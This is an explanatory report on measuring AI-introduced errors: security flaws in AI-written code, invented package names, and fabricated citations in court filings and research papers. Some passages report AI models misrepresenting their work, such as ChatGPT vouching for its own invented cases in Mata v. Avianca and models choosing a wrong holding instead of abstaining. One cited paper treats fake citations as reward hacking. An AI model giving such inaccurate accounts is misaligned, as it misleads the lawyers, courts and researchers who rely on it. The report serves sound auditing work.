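Each SusVibes task comes from a place where a human programmer had already made a security mistake, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary work. By construction, the original programmers would score zero on the security tests. LSCBench has the same limitation, and its builders also preferred large projects and complicated fixes. To compare humans and agents fairly, *SecureVibeBench* reconstructs the situations in which people introduced vulnerabilities, but it has the same problem because it includes only situations where the human failed. A fair comparison would need new programmers to attempt the tasks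 without knowing about the flaw.

Memorization may also lower the agents' scores. The projects are mostly public, and much of the published code is the insecure version, so a model may have been trained on the vulnerable code. Wu and colleagues had security experts examine 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 copied the most text word for word. On SWE-bench, by contrast, memorizing the published solution raises a model's score.

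Some of the failures also depend on rules that the task description leaves out. Agents did best on memory errors, where 34% of attempts were both working and secure, because the protection is a check that careful programmers include anyway. They almost never prevented a program from revealing private information (0.7%) or from contacting internal addresses on an attacker's behalf (2.4%). Preventing these flaws requires knowing which data are private and which addresses are off limits. These are still real failures, because a good programmer would ask or choose a cautious rule, but the incomplete instructions are partly to blame.

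Better instructions help. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked hardly changed. The proportion of its working code that was vulnerable fell from 72% to about 47%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points in working and secure solutions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. The added sentence made almost no difference to the flaws that depend on unstated rules.

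Zhao and colleagues had less success with older models. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 11.8% with instructions that already included a general reminder about security. Naming the exact type of flaw to avoid raised the score only to 15.1%. Having the agent first guess which flaws might be relevant raised it to 14.5% but reduced working solutions from 57% to 50%. Anyone reporting a security score should therefore publish the exact instructions, since a single sentence can nearly double one model's score and have no effect on another's.

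### What scans of public code find

Every set task contains an opportunity for a security flaw, but much real code does not. Scans of public repositories cover both kinds of code in the proportions people publish. In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". They collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, over 90% of them credited to ChatGPT. They then removed files in which the phrase was not in a comment. CodeQL found at least one security weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files (12.1%).

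That figure covers all three languages, although Surikov's summary seems to present it as the rate for Python. Python's rate was higher, at 16.2% for ChatGPT and 18.5% for GitHub Copilot. About 9% of JavaScript files and 2.5% to 7.1% of TypeScript files had weaknesses.

Most developers who use AI don't say so in a comment, and those who do may be students or unusually careful about documentation. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything after such a comment as AI-generated, but the median distance from the comment to the first weakness was 43 lines, so a person may have written some of the flawed lines. Some of the findings, such as failing to close a file after use, are closer to poor coding practice than to flaws an attacker could exploit. The study has no human-written files for comparison, so its 12.1% could be better or worse than normal.

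Kraishan's study compares 33,596 pull requests opened by five coding agents with 4,027 opened by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. In the 8,933 pull requests that contained suitable code, Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns associated with eight types of flaw. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, a statistically significant difference. The agents left passwords or secret keys in the code less often than people did (0.9% against 2.2%).

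One agent, Claude Code, did worse than people, with a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests. Its pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people, which makes a match more likely even if each line is equally safe. The 9.5% figure also comes from only 241 pull requests. Measured per line, all the differences between agents and people were negligible.

Kraishan did not confirm that the patterns were exploitable. People may have given the agents simpler jobs, and fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from the projects that supplied the human ones, so differences in jobs or projects may have affected the result. A pull request counted as human if a person opened it, but by 2025 many of those people were probably using AI to write parts of the code, which would make human and AI code look more alike than they are.

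*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, which attract no comments, and found that 98.5% did not change the number of vulnerabilities in the project. A pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another counts as no change, so some of the 98.5% may have introduced flaws. Most changes to a program have nothing to do with security, so the percentage would probably be high for human pull requests too.

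### How 44% and 12% can both be right

Veracode's 44% is the share of tasks in which a model produced a flaw when the task gave it the opportunity. The 12% from GitHub is the share of all files in which a scanner raised an alarm, whether or not the file did anything risky. To connect them, let q be the share of files with an opportunity for a flaw and v the share of those opportunities that end in one. As before, d is the share of flawed files that the scanner catches and s the share of sound files that it passes. Then

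flagged share = q·v·d + (1 − q·v)·(1 − s)

If v is 44%, Veracode's figure, and 30% of files contain one opportunity each for a flaw, about 13.2% of all files are flawed. A scanner that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of unflawed files would flag 10.6% + 1.7%, or 12.3%, of all files, which is almost exactly what Schreiber and Tippe found.

The values for q, d and s are invented, and other combinations fit equally well. For example, 60% of files might contain an opportunity for a flaw, with developers fixing half of the flaws before publishing. The published figures can't distinguish between few files being risky and developers fixing the AI's flaws. The models and the mix of flaws also differ, since the files date from early 2024 or before and Veracode's latest models date from 2026.

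The calculation does show how each number can mislead. If a company writes login pages and payment systems, most of its files could contain a security flaw, so 12% would be too low an estimate for its code. For someone using AI to draw charts, 44% would be far too high.

The 2% figure for DevGPT snippets is consistent with this pattern. Snippets are usually shorter than files, so they have fewer places for a flaw to occur, and the researchers counted only the alarms they could confirm by hand.

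### Why user studies disagree

Sandoval (2026) stresses in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that a model's output may differ from the code a developer finally uses, because people edit, reject and rewrite what a model suggests. Measuring what developers and models produce together requires a group that works with AI and another that works without it.

The two best-known studies appeared in 2023 and seem to contradict each other. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five short security-related tasks. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than the others and were more confident in it. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students program a shopping list in C, where memory errors are easy to make. The rate of critical security errors was at most 10% higher among students with AI than among those without. In a third study, by Asare and colleagues in 2024,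 participants with GitHub Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder of two problems and did no better or worse on the easier one.

The largest of these studies, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini. The researchers recruited developers through Upwork and analysed results from 53 who used no AI, 53 who used the free version of Gemini and 53 who used the paid version. The developers had to write a small web application with user accounts and were told to pay attention to security. Reviewers then gave each working solution one point for each of five types of flaw it avoided.

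| Type of flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Forged requests from other sites | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). For paid Gemini against no AI, the regression gives p = 0.025, which rises to 0.065 after correction for three comparisons. The SQL injection figures are based on about 10 vulnerable programs out of 47 without AI and 10 out of 91 with it. Better password storage is the most promising of the improvements, but the study was too small to establish either that improvement or an overall reduction in vulnerabilities.

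The scores also leave out people whose program didn't work. This removed 12 participants from the free Gemini group, 3 from the paid group and 6 from the group without AI. If the less able developers in the free group were more likely to fail, leaving them out would make that group's average look better than it should. Jost and colleagues had already excluded 30 people who used the wrong tools or who were in the free or paid group but used no AI.

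| Study | Participants | Work | Security with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues, 2023 | 47 | Short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Worse |
| Sandoval and colleagues, 2023 | 58 students | Shopping list in C | Little difference |
| Asare and colleagues, 2024 | 25 | Two tasks in C | Better on the harder task |
| Jost and colleagues, 2026 | 159 | Web application in Python | No significant difference |

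Part of the disagreement may be chance, because the first three studies were small. They also used different tasks and assistants. Perry's participants had a model from OpenAI's early Codex series, several generations behind the Gemini models, and Gemini's paid version dates from 2024. Sandoval notes that programmers make so many errors in C, with or without AI, that these can hide a difference between the groups. Sandoval adds that the result might be different for a web application, where other flaws are more common. Jost's team tested a web application and found no harm from AI, although with newer tools.

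The confidence that Perry observed may not be limited to AI users. In the Gemini study, participants rated the security of their own code at 5.2 out of 7 without AI and at 5.4 to 5.5 with it, yet the average program contained about three of the five flaws. Developers in all three groups thought their code was much safer than it was. They may therefore be poor judges of which code needs a security review.

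### Vulnerabilities traced back to AI

The fourth method starts with confirmed, published vulnerabilities. For each one, a researcher finds the change that fixed it, traces the project's history back to the change that introduced it, and checks that earlier change for signs that AI wrote it, such as an agent's account name or signature. This avoids a scanner's false alarms and shows that the flaw reached users. Wu and colleagues mention reports of agent-written programs that stored secret keys in plain text or had broken logins, and attackers had already exploited some of them.

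A count of traced vulnerabilities is a poor measure of risk. It leaves out AI-written changes without a signature, flaws that nobody has found and most private software. It also grows when more agents start signing their work. Comparing signed changes with the rest requires knowing what share of all changes are signed. If 8 of 100 new vulnerabilities came from signed changes, that would be alarming with only 1% of changes signed but unremarkable with 10%.

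Vulnerabilities often go undiscovered for years, and most AI-written code is recent, so comparing it with all human-written code would make it look safer than it is. It would be fairer to compare signed and unsigned changes made to the same projects in the same month, counting the vulnerabilities found in each group over an equal period.

### Invented package names

Programs use packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes name a package that does not exist, a flaw that can be detected without an attack or an expert. At first, this only makes the installation fail. But an attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can register it and upload malicious code. The next developer who follows the model's suggestion will then install that code.

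To measure how often this happens, researchers can extract every package name from the generated code and look it up in the registry. The name in a program can differ from the name in the registry, so the check must match the two. Python code that imports `yaml`, for example, normally needs a package called PyYAML. The check must also allow for companies' private packages, which no public registry lists. An invented name will pass a simple lookup if an attacker has already registered it, so the check should use a copy of the registry from before the model produced the code, or at least the date on which each package first appeared.

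Like the check for fabricated citations, this check doesn't show whether a real package is the right one. An existing package may be abandoned or insecure, or may not do what the program needs.

### Whether AI code is less secure or there is just more of it

The studies that compare AI with people do not show that AI-written code is generally less secure. In Kraishan's data, agents' pull requests matched fewer suspicious patterns than human ones. Researchers who examined the DevGPT snippets concluded that AI-generated code was about as likely to be vulnerable as developers' code. Of the four user studies, only Perry's found that AI made code less secure. The much worse figures from Veracode, LSCBench and SusVibes come from tests without a fair human score to compare them with.

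Even if AI code has a lower flaw rate than human code, a large enough increase in volume can raise the total number of vulnerabilities. Suppose agents wrote all of a company's pull requests and each was 0.63 times as likely to contain a flaw as a human one, the ratio between Kraishan's 2.9% and 4.6%. If the number of pull requests rose 2.5-fold, as it did for the developers in the study by Demirer and colleagues, the number of flawed pull requests would rise by 58%. With the 23% increase that Chen and Stratton measured across whole firms, it would fall by 22%. The break-even point is an increase of about 59%. These ratios come from different groups of developers and from unconfirmed patterns, so the result is only a rough guide.

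Reviewers also have less time for each change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about nine times as many pull requests as before went without human review. If reviewers used to catch some vulnerabilities, more would get through there even with AI writing the same number of flaws per change as people do. Automated reviewers may have caught some of them, but nobody measured how many.

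The studies that compare AI code with human code leave out the flaws where AI does worst. In LSCBench, agents almost never protected private information or blocked requests to forbidden addresses, and they wrote working code that properly controlled who could do what in fewer than a fifth of attempts. Kraishan's eight search patterns do not cover these flaws, and the Gemini study did not score them. People may do just as badly, since every LSCBench task began with a vulnerability in existing code. But until a study gives programmers and current agents the same tasks and tests their code with the same attacks, the finding that AI code is about as secure as human code applies only to the flaws that are easiest to recognize.

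## Checking citations in court filings

AI models that invent package names also invent court decisions. American lawyers support most of their arguments by citing earlier decisions. As with packages, a lookup can show that a cited case exists but not that it is the right one. Since 2023, courts worldwide have written more than 2,000 decisions on AI-invented material. These decisions are an unusually large public record of errors that the people responsible for the work missed, but it includes only errors that someone later caught.

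### The four checks

A reference such as 995 F.2d 348 gives a volume, a series of published decisions and the page on which the case begins. Lawyers often add the page of the exact passage they rely on. Anyone checking the reference should answer four questions, starting with the cheapest:

1. Does the case exist? Look up the volume and page, and compare the name of the case printed there with the name in the filing. A database lookup settles this.
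2. Is the quotation in it? Search the full text of the decision for the exact words. A computer can do the matching, but a person should check whose words they are, since they may come from a dissenting judge or from an argument that the court rejected.
3. Does the case hold what the filing says it holds? A lawyer has to read it to find out.
4. Is it still good law? Commercial legal databases list later decisions that overruled or limited a case. A lookup finds the list, but a lawyer has to read those decisions to see whether they affect the point in the filing.

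Even the first check of a citation can go wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns that a quick search may confirm a case's name without confirming the volume and page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example of the opposite problem. An AI model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case that begins on that page is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

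A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake, because free databases are incomplete. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly reported 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 wrongly reported 25.0%. Before accusing anyone, a checker should search a commercial database such as Westlaw or LexisNexis.

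The fourth check has a similar weakness. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI models could identify cited documents that were no longer in force. With a complete record of which documents had replaced which, the models did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries from the record, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the documents alone, because they treated a missing entry as a sign that the document was still in force. The test did not use case law specifically, but the result probably matters there too.

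### How well AI models do these checks

Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and added AI-written case summaries, most of which were wrong. They gave several models search tools and access to CourtListener to find the errors. GPT-5 found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names, 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of decisions often lack the original page numbers.

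GPT-5 detected 84.4% of errors overall, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, detected 62.8% of errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were correct. Half of the excerpts from the briefs contained a planted error. In ordinary filings, where errors are presumably rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false. The agents also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, which were all written before ChatGPT existed.

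The 83.2% for misstated holdings is probably too high for real filings, where a cited case often deals with the right subject but doesn't support the specific claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this harder problem by showing 14 model configurations a legal passage and the text of the source it cited. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number within the same case, the models tended to accept any page on the same topic, and they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

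The models that found the most errors also raised many false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but rejected 34.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and rejected 4.1% of the valid citations. Some of the missed errors may not have been errors, since three legal analysts who labelled a small sample disagreed with Verma's labels 12% to 16% of the time, but that is too little disagreement to explain detection rates this low.

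### Why a real database does not prevent misrepresentation

Legal research products try to prevent invented cases by giving the model real ones. The program searches a legal database for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer that cites those passages. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces fabricated citations because the model can copy a reference from a real document instead of producing one from memory.

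But the search selects passages by how closely they match the question, and a close match may not support the answer. Two decisions may discuss the same rule in the same words and reach opposite results. The model may also overstate what a passage says, or attach the citation to a sentence it wrote from memory. Every citation in the answer would then pass the first check but could still fail the third.

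Retrieval also goes wrong when the right case is not among the results. The model should then report no match, but *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) shows that models often choose the closest case instead. Demir removed the description of a cited case's holding from each of 5,314 court opinion passages and tested whether models could pick the right description from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, the list had a similar description from another case in place of the right one, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding for 38% to 86% of these passages. They were mostly small, inexpensive models running with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better.

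A second model can catch some of these mistakes. Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of passages when Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed. But the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

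In a 2025 journal article, Magesh and colleagues reported the best-known test of complete products. According to Demir, legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though some were advertised as free of hallucinations. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, lists the products as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a rate of 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model, so retrieval seems to have reduced hallucinations without eliminating them. These rates are per question, so they can't be compared directly with the share of false references in a brief.

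The findings apply to products from 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for that reason, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of the current versions. Individual cases show that errors still occur, but not how often. In April 2026, in United States v. Farris, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

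Newer general-purpose models don't always produce fewer false citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had been the free default in ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures exclude real cases cited for something they don't hold. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

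### Two cases in which AI checked AI

Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in June 2023, is the best-known case of this kind. Charlotin summarizes the order in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Lawyers suing the airline Avianca over a passenger's injury used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database was limited. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers defended them and submitted purported copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written the copies, which contained more false citations.

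The lawyers had relied on ChatGPT to confirm its own output. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, partly because they had refused to admit the problem once others raised it. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark case in the same court, ended much worse for the client. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He said he found cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself.

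The three AI reviews can't have been independent and effective checks. If each had caught half of the remaining false citations, the brief would have needed about 112 at the start to end up with 14, far more than it could plausibly have contained. The reviews may also have added some of the false citations while revising the text.

When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer included another false citation in his reply and cited one more nonexistent case in a further brief. In February 2026, Judge Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a ruling on its defence. In October, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem.

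A human check can also fail if nobody repeats it after the draft is corrected. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports an order of 18 May 2026 against a lawyer whose law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The brief still contained seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented the decision. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

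Penalties are a poor measure of how serious the errors were, because courts also punish lawyers for how they respond when the errors are found. In Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty in February 2026 and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found a median penalty of $3,000 among American cases that involved lawyers and listed a dollar amount. The largest was $110,204.38, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, where the court objected that the lawyers had deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases were meant to support.

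### What the Charlotin database includes

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the main public list of court cases involving AI-invented material. It covers court and tribunal decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which the court found or implied that someone relied on such material, usually a false citation. Charlotin also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He leaves out accusations on which no court ruled and does not try to track all false citations or all use of AI in court.

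The table gives dated counts from stored copies of the database, a 2025 mailing-list post by Derek M. Jones, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Vaquill, and Demir.

| Date | Cases listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | Derek M. Jones |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 25 April 2026 | 1,352 | Charlotin |
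| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |

Charlotin's list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day in 2026, but the rate did not clearly rise during 2026. Either the problem is no longer growing as quickly, or Charlotin and his contributors can't add cases any faster.

The United States accounted for 1,492 entries on 12 October 2026. By Vaquill's count, 885 of these involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Self-represented people made up 59%, almost the same as the 58% in the data Pfefferkorn downloaded a year earlier. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

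These numbers don't show that self-represented people make more errors per filing, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submits. Their errors may also be easier to catch. A self-represented person often faces a lawyer who has access to a commercial database, whereas a lawyer's false citation may go unnoticed by an opponent who has no lawyer or database access. For similar reasons, Pfefferkorn's finding that 90% of the law firms involved had 25 or fewer lawyers doesn't show that small firms are more careless.

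The database can't be used to rank AI tools either. Only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries name the tool, and ChatGPT appears most often in those entries at least partly because so many people use it.

### From a filed error to a database entry

An error enters the database only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin or a contributor finds the decision. The detection rate used for code review or testing corresponds to the first of these stages, so the database misses many errors even among those that people detect. If n, w and r are the probabilities of the three stages, then

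recorded filings = filings with errors × n × w × r

Suppose that people notice 50% of the filings with errors, judges mention 40% of those in decisions, and the database includes 80% of those decisions. The database would then cover 16% of the filings with errors, and 2,203 records would represent about 13,800 filings. If people notice only 10%, the database would cover 3.2%, and the total would be about 69,000. All of these probabilities are invented. The calculation also treats each record as one filing, although the Flycatcher case involved three.

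Nobody has measured n. Opposing lawyers and judges catch some errors by looking up citations and others because the text looks odd. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026), a brief in one New York case still contained an AI tool's introduction to its "revised and more coherent version of the text". As AI-written briefs become more polished, fewer will contain such obvious signs of AI use.

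The value of w is also unknown. A judge may notice a false citation and ignore it, or suspect a problem and not investigate. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, decided in January 2026, the court issued a warning without establishing whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin's checking program, which he offers to users, then found at least two false citations and several misrepresentations.

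Later additions to the database give some evidence on r. Demir counts 1,264 cases from 2026 among the 2,203 listed on 19 October 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. The database listed only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so unless Charlotin has since removed entries, it contained at most 76% of the decisions written by then. The share was lower if some decisions are still missing.

The chance that someone notices an error also depends on its type. A reader can find out in a minute that a case is fake, but has to read a real case to see that it doesn't support the argument. If filings contained equal numbers of both errors, and people noticed 50% of the fakes but only 5% of the misrepresentations, the database would contain ten times as many fakes as misrepresentations. In the actual database, 933 of the 2,203 cases involve a real authority cited for something it doesn't support.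 Some of these probably came to light only because a fake citation in the same filing made someone read the rest closely.

Recorded errors can also rise because people check more citations. Publicity about earlier cases has probably made judges and lawyers more likely to notice false citations, but this is unlikely to explain a rise from 14 cases involving American lawyers to several hundred.

The opposite mistake is to divide the recorded cases by all litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. The numerator leaves out errors that nobody caught or recorded, and the denominator includes cases in which nobody used AI. The true share of AI-assisted filings with false citations must be higher, but these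 figures can't show by how much.

A random sample of filings would avoid most of these problems, but no published audit of that kind seems to exist. The closest study, *The New Pro Se* (2026), examined 12,451 federal complaints by people representing themselves. Among recent complaints not written on a standard form, those flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others. The study did not check whether the citations were correct. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would raise r for decisions with sanctions, but would not capture errors that nobody noticed.

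An audit could draw filings at random from court records, including some from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to measure how often lawyers made citation errors without it. Software could look up every citation, and a person could confirm each apparent fake in a commercial database. Lawyers who don't know the filing dates could then read a random sample of the cited passages to find misrepresentations. If ten of 1,000 filings contained a fabricated case, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The lookups would be fairly cheap, but the federal records system charges by the page, and the lawyers' reading time would cost much more.

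## Checking references in research papers

Research papers are easier to audit than court filings because large archives provide them in bulk and free indexes list most of the works that papers cite. Researchers have therefore checked millions of papers, including ones nobody had complained about. These audits all found that fabricated citations have multiplied since 2023 and that few are caught, but their estimates of how many exist differ widely.

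### The steps of a large audit

The audit by Zhao and colleagues, from May 2026, is the largest, with 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers date from 2020 to 2025. They come from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN for social science and law) and from PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles. The audit has five steps:

1. Extract each reference, from the authors' source files where possible and otherwise from the PDF, and separate the title from the rest.
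2. Search for the title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two free indexes, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references.
3. Clean up the remainder with an AI model, GPT-4o-mini. Dropping entries that are not academic works, such as news articles, left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting garbled titles again and repeating the search left 1.54%.
4. Look up what is left in Google Scholar, and accept a reference if a clear match turns up or if several other papers cite a work with the same title.
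5. Subtract the rate of unmatched references that existed before AI writing tools.

Because the search uses only titles, a reference with a real title but the wrong authors passes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, gives an example of a reference with the right title and conference but every author wrong. The names belonged to prominent scholars in the field who had published nothing together that year.

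In the fourth step, the audit may also accept an invented reference if several papers repeat it, because Google Scholar then lists it as a cited work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, so this kind of check will become less reliable.

### Subtracting the old errors

Before ChatGPT, unmatched references mostly had formatting problems or cited works missing from the indexes. The rate of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, and Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the baseline.

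If 0.60% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 0.99% in 2025, then 990 of every 100,000 references from 2025 are unmatched. About 600 would have been unmatched at the 2021 rate, so the estimate is 390 fabricated citations, or 0.39% of all references. The calculation cannot identify which citations are fabricated. It is close to the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the 2021 unmatched rate as the false-alarm rate and a detection rate of 100%. The estimate is too low because the true detection rate is below 100%.

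The method could instead overestimate fabrication if the background rate of unmatched references has risen. For example, authors may now cite more new preprints that the indexes have not yet listed, and the method would count the increase as fabrication. A slow change of that kind does not fit the data well, though, because the unmatched rate rose most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this was when AI tools began to search the web and assemble reference lists by themselves.

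By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. Across the four archives, that amounts to about 12,700 fabricated citations in that month, 8,140 of them in PubMed Central. The headline figure of 146,932 fabricated citations for 2025 assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues examined a random 10% of papers and must have scaled up the result.

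### Where false alarms come from

An audit without a baseline or a manual check can be badly wrong. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) ran 5,514 references from 50 surveys of AI research through an automated pipeline and reported that 17% were "phantoms" that led to no real work. By the paper's own breakdown, 78.5% of these phantoms were real papers whose references the program had garbled when it read the PDF. Another 16.4% had broken links, some of which the program had cut short. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the 5,514, resembled nothing in the indexes.

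The 17% also stayed flat from September 2024 to January 2026, when other audits found steep increases. İlter took this as a sign that bad referencing had become permanent, but a flat rate is also what a constant level of PDF errors would produce. The paper now has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

Manual checks confirmed few of the warnings. *Testing Our Foundations* found that 30 of 464 suspicious references were fabricated. *HalluCitation Matters*, the audit of computational linguistics conferences, flagged 2,950 papers and confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of them. Manual checks confirmed 77% of the papers with four or more flagged references but only 5% of those with one. However, 123 of the 295 confirmed papers had just one flagged reference, so checking only papers with several would have missed them.

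Programs for checking a single paper have the same problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five of them in 2026 on three documents with 104 references. Of those references, 33 had errors, ranging from invented works to wrong links.

| Program | Problems found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
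| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At these rates, RefChecker would raise about 25 warnings on a list of 50 sound references. The test covered only three documents, and HalRef works best on papers in one conference format. Still, an editor who rejected papers because of such warnings would mostly be rejecting them over a program's errors in reading PDFs.

### Why two audits of the same archive disagree

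Topaz and colleagues audited PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program looked up the identification number in each reference and compared the record with the reference. A mismatched reference counted as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, and as an ordinary error if it appeared in any of them.

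This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 was affected in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold. The "12-fold" increase cited in news reports refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

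Zhao and colleagues' total of 146,932 fabricated references for a single year is 36 times the 4,046 that Topaz and colleagues found in PubMed Central in more than three years. Zhao and colleagues also covered three other archives, but these account for only a small part of the difference. For PubMed Central alone, they estimate 8,140 fabricated references for August 2025, twice Topaz and colleagues' total.

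The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues skipped references without an identifier. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, they required a PubMed number, which left out 23% of the 125.6 million references. (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* says that a DOI, another kind of identifier, was enough.) An article that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so a reference to it can enter the audit only if it carries an invented number or one that belongs to a different article. Most fabricated references probably have no number and fall into the skipped 23%. If all the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central (0.27% of references) were in that group, they would make up about 1.2% of it, and both audits could be right.

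The two audit teams also treated doubtful cases differently. Topaz and colleagues filtered out anything that might be a formatting problem. Of the references their program flagged as fabricated, 91% really were. If that rate holds for the final count, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms. According to Practical Neurology, they did not estimate what share of fabricated references the program catches, so the number it missed is unknown. Zhao and colleagues' excess includes any kind of mismatch that became more common, since they did not judge references individually.

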